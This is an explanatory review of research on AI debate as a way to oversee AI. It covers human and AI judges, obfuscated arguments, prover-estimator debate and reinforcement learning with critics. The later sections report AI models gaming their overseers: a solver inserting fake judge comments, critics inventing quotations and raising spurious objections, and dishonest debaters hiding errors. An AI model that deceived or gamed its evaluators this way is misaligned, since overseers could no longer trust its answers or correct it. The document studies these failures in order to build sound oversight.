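Most people have an opinion about COVID-19, but Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have only a vague idea, so that participants' starting beliefs would be weaker. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, and each participant judged a single debate or consultancy.

Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers call those who answered correctly *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and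 gave up when supersonic travel proved unworkable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. On supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply follows logically from a false premise. It would appeal to a judge who already thought that supersonic airliners had never flown. The judge had no certified quotations to settle the matter and was not allowed to look anything up.

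Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and did not rise after consultancy. Most of the gain from debate came from erroneous judges, those with the wrong general idea, whose accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% for grounded judges. However, erroneous judges had more room to improve, and neither group's change was statistically significant on its own. Erroneous judges stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment, so they usually still chose the wrong side after a debate.

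People who questioned a consultant became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58.2 to 67.9.

### How much of the gain is real?

Guessing again could account for a little over half of the debate group's gain. The comparison with consultancy can't rule this out, because the consultancy group started so close to 50% that guessing again would barely have changed its accuracy. The comparison does rule out some other explanations. People who questioned a consultant also answered twice, spent time on the topic and read three rounds of fluent AI prose. If any of these were enough to improve answers, consultancy should have improved them too.

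Debate's nine-point lead in the final scores is also uncertain. If the procedures were equally good, about one in four experiments with groups of this size (92 and 80 people) would show a gap at least that large.

Better evidence comes from two groups that Carro and colleagues recruited for a study of discussion. Both groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion, so those answers can be added to the first group's.

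| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after debate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The combined group started so close to 50% that guessing again could explain at most 1.5 points of its ten-point gain. If people had changed their answers at random, about as many would have moved away from the truth as towards it, and a split as uneven as 58 to 25 would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments. Debate therefore seems to have helped these judges by about ten points rather than sixteen.

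Judges still ended up wrong about two times in five, and of the 167 people who began with the wrong answer, only 58 changed it. A supervisor who relied on one such judge would approve many false answers. The experiment also didn't include double consultancy, so it can't show whether the debaters' exchange helped or whether reading both sides was enough.

The answer key may also be unreliable. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from specialist sources such as NASA, but no experts in the ten fields checked the finished pairs.

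In another version, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time. This was not significantly better than chance, and the participants had already been right 50.6% of the time on the earlier question, so the result is weak evidence for Carro and colleagues' view that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

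### Confidence, votes and discussion

If some judges are more reliable than others, a supervisor could listen mainly to the more reliable ones. Judges' confidence after reading a debate was a useful guide to accuracy. In a combined sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the verdicts and raised accuracy only slightly, to 75.0%.

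Combining several judges' answers helped too. For their analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave confident judges' votes more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest accuracy that human judges reached in the study.

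This is about what Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* at 58.6%, the combined accuracy above, this comes to 62.8%. Weighting votes by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right than a simple majority did, a gain of less than three points. Voting also could not overcome a shared misconception. The weighted vote after the debate was right in 44.4% of groups where most members were erroneous, compared with 86.1% of groups where most were grounded.

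Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

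Discussion had worked far better for logic puzzles, where one person with a proof could convert a whole group. Here nobody had a proof, and the members, who had all read the same debate, could do little more than tell one another which side had impressed them. For questions like these, a supervisor would do better to collect the judges' verdicts separately and count them than to have the judges discuss the question together.

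### AI judges with beliefs of their own

Prior beliefs also bias AI models used as judges. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from a collection of 27,756. A bare assertion that matched a model's prior beliefs typically scored 6 or 7 out of 7, while a well-made argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2, even under instructions to judge only the rhetoric.

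This bias does little harm when the model's beliefs are true. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges, most of which could already answer the questions correctly. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
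| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma is a small model, and after a debate between much stronger models, its accuracy was no better than chance. The other judges already knew most of the facts being debated, so they had little to learn, but they could still be persuaded to reject facts they knew.

The researchers created AI judges who started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but was still wrong about four times in five. These results may be weak evidence about sincere error, though, because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate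 gave it good reason. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with a gentler method, giving AI judges personas with backgrounds and beliefs modelled on those of the study's human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people. It isn't clear why personas helped. The AI judges' training data may also have included the facts about COVID-19, so their higher score doesn't necessarily mean they weigh arguments better than people do.

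Conformity also weakened panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned the true belief to some copies and the false belief to others. When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion cut its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When it didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more copies of the same model didn't reliably help, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

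### When the AI supplies the belief

Knowing which answer an AI system gave, and thinking the system is usually right, is enough to bias judges who have no opinion about the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position. Their AI model answered three out of four questions correctly, whereas the usual consultant is wrong half the time. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

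A judge who trusts such a model completely will be right 75% of the time. A judge who reasons carefully should start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the model's answer and reject that answer only if the evidence against it is more than three times as strong as the evidence for it. On the quarter of questions where the model is wrong, this sensible starting point favours the wrong answer.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave an initial answer alone, then questioned the model freely. Half of them first read an argument the model had written for each answer, a setup that resembles double consultancy.

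Participants who only questioned the model finished with 69% of their answers right, significantly worse than if they had believed it every time. Those who also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not a significant improvement. The arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong, without a matching loss where it was right, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The model was wrong on only one question in four, so the benefit barely affected the total. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit when AI judges heard an opponent answer a mistaken adviser.

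Participants could partly tell when to doubt the model. After talking to it, their odds on its answer were about 4.5 times higher when it was right and 2.2 times higher when it was wrong. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model had started with the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions won't work against a model that lies consistently.

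They also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

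### More time and better tools

The second study gave people much more help. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

The lists didn't help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert to anything useful, so better lists might have helped.

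On average, participants were more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them than before, even in the later part of the study, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have gained confidence in the model's conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of its reasoning.

One question, for example, asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 also translated the opening words as "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked up those opening words would find that GPT-4 was right about them and might trust it more. But both options began with the same words, so checking them couldn't show which option was correct.

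Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as people who saw one, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, and two others got 50% and 58%. The comparison is tentative because the group was so small, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer first moved almost everyone's accuracy towards the AI's 75%, which raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the best.

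## Arguments too complex for the judge to check

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study spent about 20 minutes researching each question, so they could check only part of the model's reasoning. If an argument is long enough, no judge can check more than a tiny part of it. A debate can still settle the question if the debaters lead the judge to the step that decides it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

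Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how much money is in an account that opened with £500 and has had eight transactions. Alice claims the balance is £740, but it is really £640. The rules require her to write down the balance after every transaction.

| Transaction | Amount (£) | Balance according to Alice (£) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +120 | 620 |
| 2 | −80 | 540 |
| 3 | +200 | 740 |
| 4 | −150 | 590 |
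| 5 | +90 | 780 |
| 6 | −60 | 720 |
| 7 | +50 | 770 |
| 8 | −30 | 740 |

Bob has done the sums himself, and he points to transaction 5. The judge adds £90 to £590, gets £680 rather than Alice's £780, and rules against her. The judge would need to do only this one addition even if the account had a million transactions.

But Bob has to point to the right line. Alice's balance after transaction 7 is also false, though it follows correctly from the line above. If Bob chose that line, the judge would add £50 to £720, get £770, and rule for Alice.

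Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read in a debate like this. They represent a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which turns two bits (ones or zeros) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. If there are *s* gates, the judge reads at most

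log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. Bob needs log₂(*s*) bits to name one gate out of *s*, and the other three bits are Alice's values for the gate's output and its two inputs. For about a million gates, the total is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds only one more.

More generally, they prove that for any question a debate of reasonable length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. Alice still has to write everything down, so only the judge saves effort. The proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find the faulty gate.

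Debaters can narrow disputes about things other than arithmetic in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI model submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then objects that one step uses a code library that doesn't work as claimed. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it is for a different version. A human judge can look up which version is in use without understanding the rest of the code.

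### Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

*Writeup* describes debates between people that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes.

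Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore made debaters split their arguments into short claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim at a time. The winner of the final, narrow dispute won the whole debate.

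Under these rules, ambiguous wording became a serious problem. Debaters had only 250 characters to describe concepts that the judge often didn't know, and a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. Suppose Alice says that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first figure, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Both lists include 5, but each looks fine by itself, and the debate continues on only one of them.

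The team's solution was *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debaters went on to examine. Bob could ask one copy of Alice whether her first range includes 5 and ask another whether her second range does. If both say yes, she has counted 5 twice. If either says no, one of her figures is wrong. Developers can easily save copies of an AI model but not of a person, so the team designed a human version with two players on each side.

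Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. It also makes debate more powerful in theory, because perfect debaters can then settle any question in the class NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

### An error that nobody can find

Cross-examination can catch a debater who changes her story, but it can't reveal an error if she doesn't know where it is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The prime-number game fails when a debater makes this kind of argument, which is called an obfuscated argument.

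Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which one. Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he can only pick a step at random for the judge to check, so the judge finds the error 1% of the time. Checking ten different steps would find it 10% of the time, and the judge would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

Finding a few correct steps also gives the judge very little evidence that the whole argument is sound. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one such error. After checking one random step and finding it correct, the judge should be 50.3% confident that the argument is sound. After ten correct steps, that rises only to 52.6%.

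True conclusions can also depend on 100 steps. A dishonest opponent can then say there must be a mistake somewhere, without saying where. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't. Obfuscated falsehoods will win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find an error, but complicated truths will lose if the judge rejects them all.

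An honest debater may not be able to remove the judge's doubts. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only 37%. Barnes and Christiano saw this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions. Each argument had around 30 parts when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single part to favour the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

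Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Mathematicians have fast tests that show it is not prime, but those tests don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number and none above it either. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater can't be expected to always know which, because that knowledge would be enough to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. They were more worried about their physics questions, because they could construct a misleading argument for every one and saw no obvious way to tell it from an honest argument. They gave examples but did not measure how often such arguments fooled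 judges.

Even an expert who is certain of the answer may be unable to find the error in an opposing argument, because a debate requires steps that a layperson can follow, and these may be very different from the expert's own reasoning. For example, an engineer might know from experience that a bridge design is unsafe but be unable to say which of 100 unfamiliar calculations is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose an error. The argument has to be fairly short, or able to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

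### Estimating where the error might be

*Prover-estimator debate* is an attempt to solve this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the final claim. Because Alice has to show that Bob's estimate is wrong, he wins if neither of them can find the error.

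In the 100-step example, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still say that the conclusion is false, since he thinks exactly one step is wrong. Suppose Alice says that his estimate for some step is too low. A simplified version of the scoring rule gives her 0.01 points if the step is right and takes away 0.99 if it is wrong. She doesn't know where the error is either, so her average score is

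0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

and she gains nothing by hiding an error from both of them.

But if Alice is honest and all 100 steps are right, she gains only 0.01 points by challenging the same estimate. Bob can therefore cast doubt on a true conclusion with almost no penalty by doubting every step slightly. The method requires arguments whose conclusions still hold despite small doubts like these, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *stability*.

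They measure an argument's stability with a number, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρε. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that ρ also determines how easily Bob can catch a lie. If the conclusion is false and he picks a supporting claim at random, with suitable odds for each, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

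| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps are right | 100 | at least 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, so a majority do | 50 | at least 2% |
| Two-thirds of studies support the conclusion, so a majority do | 4 | at least 25% |

In the last row, if there is really no majority, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those she listed as supporting her, so Bob doesn't need to read her whole list. When she claims 50 out of 99, a single false entry could reverse the result, so he may have to check all 50.

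### What the theory proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee herself a minimum reward if she has a stable argument and knows whether each part of it is true. If her opponent lies at the start, he eventually has to contradict himself or the human judge. Because the rewards grow each round, she then gains more than she has lost so far.

They also prove that Bob can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without doing much more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the error. The method therefore errs on the side of rejecting arguments, and a true conclusion may lose if nobody can find a stable argument for it.

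These guarantees apply on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's work also grows very quickly with *q*, the number of claims Alice makes in each round. The formula for his work contains the factor 2³*ᵠ*, which is about a billion for ten claims. Irving added in an online discussion that Alice and Bob need similar knowledge, because a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. The first version of the proof also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three additional co-authors found and fixed.

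Li and colleagues improve on the method by letting Bob either challenge one of Alice's claims or show that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses. Honesty is then the best strategy on every individual question. Suppose Alice splits her claim into 99 parts and splits each part the same way, for three levels in total, with ρ equal to 4 at each level. Checking everything would require 970,299 judgements. If Bob chooses at random, he reaches a false claim at least once in 64 attempts on average, so about 290 attempts give him a 99% chance of exposing a lie.

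They also show that no set of rules could do much better without further assumptions about the human judgements, so the obstacle is in the unstable arguments themselves.

It isn't clear how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that one can construct a stable argument whenever there is enough independent evidence, but that somebody has to know the evidence is independent. Goldman's novice had the same difficulty in deciding whether two experts had reached their views independently.

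Barnes replied that the work was impressive but did not solve her original examples, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. If so, some of the questions they debated may have had stable arguments that nobody thought of.

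### A first test with AI models

The proofs show which strategies would win, but AI models may not learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play the prover and the estimator. The questions came from the story collection used in earlier debate experiments, and stronger AI models decided whether the final claims were true.

Neither player learned reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover behaved much as it had before training. In one debate that Guan and Hou published, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

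Guan and Hou suspect that the rewards, although correct in theory, don't give models a clear enough signal to learn from. But models that can't break down a claim sensibly are a poor test of this idea. Guan and Hou included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the method. Much stronger models were available by 2026, but training even the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds had taken Guan and Hou four days.

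### When the judge can check only a few facts

Narrowing a dispute gives the judge a particular step to check. Otherwise the judge has to choose what to check, and may do worse than a judge who checks nothing. In a small experiment in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the countries but could ask another copy of the model that had them whether particular statements were true. The table shows the percentage of debates the judge decided correctly.

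| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | not tested |

With one or two questions, the larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes as it did with none. In about 60% of the new mistakes, the model that answered the judge's questions had wrongly rejected something the honest debater said. For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that one country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the country had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the model should have replied that the text did not address the point. It answered "no" instead, which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

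In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took that as a sign that the whole case was right. People in Recchia and colleagues' study may have made a similar mistake when they confirmed part of GPT-4's reasoning and became more confident in its wrong answer.

The larger judge was already almost perfect without any facts, so checks could do little except lower its accuracy. A few checks might help more on harder questions. The perfect score with 20 questions came from only 39 debates, but it suggests that checks do harm when a judge makes only a few and then trusts the result too much.

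### When the judge makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses the case where a person questions a single AI model and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. The risk of accepting a false claim depends on how often a false claim would pass a check and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. More checks reduce this risk but give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

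The table shows how these two risks can interact if the person gets 2% of checks wrong, at random and in either direction.

| Type of check | Number of checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would expose a false claim half the time | 5 | 3% | 90% |
| Would expose a false claim half the time | 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| One of 100 steps, in an argument with one error if false | 10 | 74% | 82% |
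| One of 100 steps, in an argument with one error if false | 100 | 0.3% | 13% |

Five checks of the more powerful kind are enough for the judge to decide fairly reliably. With the 100-step argument, the judge either accepts most false claims or rejects most true ones. Even checking every step doesn't help much, because a judge who is right about each step 98% of the time will probably mistake at least one of 100 correct steps for an error.

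A powerful check has to come from the structure of the problem. For example, a simple randomised test catches an error in the multiplication of two large tables of numbers at least half the time. Few disputes between experts allow a similar test. The analysis can't show how often real people make mistakes, because its simulations used only AI models.

People can still be unreliable judges when they see an argument one step at a time. The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable. Even a short step can be hard to judge without the rest of the argument.

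### When a program checks every step

In mathematics, a program can often do the checking instead. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find out whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. According to the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

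Nobody had to persuade a judge that this proof was right, because Lean checked it. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so it catches a single error among thousands of correct steps. Confidence, fluency and the reader's prior beliefs don't affect the result.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker limit on the running time than the written paper gives. The weaker limit is still enough to disprove the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store, so it doesn't solve real puzzles any faster. A reader who checked only whether the proof had passed could easily miss this.

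Prover-estimator debate is worst at handling arguments like mathematical proofs, which usually fail if one step is wrong, but these are also the arguments that machines check best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. In a dispute about a new drug, for example, a program could check the statistical calculations while the debaters argued about whether the trials had recruited suitable patients.

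This division leaves out arguments that need every step to be right but contain steps no program can check. A safety case for a new kind of reactor might depend on dozens of engineering judgements, and a mistake in any one could make the design unsafe. Engineers could make the argument more stable by adding independent evidence for each judgement. Without that evidence, a judge who checks a few of the judgements and finds no mistake has learned little about the rest.

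## Using competing arguments to oversee AI

A judge's mistake can do more harm when a developer uses the verdict to train an AI model than in a one-off dispute, because it also affects how the model answers later questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process rewards answers the judge approves, whether or not they are true.

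### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

Suppose a model usually writes plain solutions to mathematics problems, but one time in 50 it bluffs by stating a result confidently and skipping the hard steps. The figures below are invented.

| | Plain solution | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 40% |
| Judge approves it if correct | 90% | 95% |
| Judge approves it if wrong | 30% | 80% |
| Judge approves it overall | 72% | 86% |
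| Judge accuracy | 84% | 50% |

Before training, bluffs are so rare that the judge is right about 83% of the time, which might satisfy a tester. But bluffs win more approval. If each round of training changes each style's share in proportion to its approval rate, bluffs make up half of the answers after 22 rounds and 98% after 44. By then, although the judge's standards haven't changed, only 41% of the model's answers are correct, down from 69%, and the judge is right 51% of the time.

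Random mistakes do much less damage than systematic ones. A judge who gets 10% of verdicts wrong at random still approves 90% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones, so the model learns to be correct. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do research, arguing that if developers train these systems on human approval, the systems' remaining mistakes will be mostly the kind that reviewers miss.

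A critic can remove the incentive to bluff. If criticism cut the judge's approval rate for wrong bluffs from 80% to 30%, the judge would approve only 56% of all bluffs, a lower rate than for plain solutions. But the critic also learns from the verdicts, so it may find its own ways to mislead the judge.

### Training with a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to act as both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic responded to the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against the solver. A comparison version had no critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

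Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

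Slower learning may explain part of the result. Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of the training examples taught it to solve problems. A solver that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Training a version without a critic equally slowly would show how much the critic itself contributed.

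The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were similarly swayed by the number of claims. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge by default unless the rules prevent it, but acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

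Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

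The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

### Why the results differ

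Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver also became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A solver can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. Suppose the critic's attacks cut the judge's approval of correct answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, so its verdict on any one solution is a poor guide. But a correct answer is still six times as likely as a wrong one to win approval, so the solver still does better by being correct.

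Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problems also mattered. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems they used, so they had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left the model room to improve as both a solver and a critic.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge recognise correct answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any models. The critic could agree or disagree with the solver. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the solver defended its own answer with no critic.

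Each judge's score was the average of how well they identified correct answers and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, a critic added to judges' scores.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
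| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges also checked answers themselves less often. Without a critic, the smaller gpt-oss model verified the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. That share fell to between 16% and 31% with a critic, and in the other correct verdicts the model mostly summarised what the critic had said.

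Five pairings are too few to show which of these factors matters more, or whether both simply reflect the judge's general ability, as Elasky and colleagues suggest in a later update.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the first critique provided all the benefit. Further replies had helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, perhaps because the critic in that study had learned to bluff during training and the solver could expose some of the bluffs.

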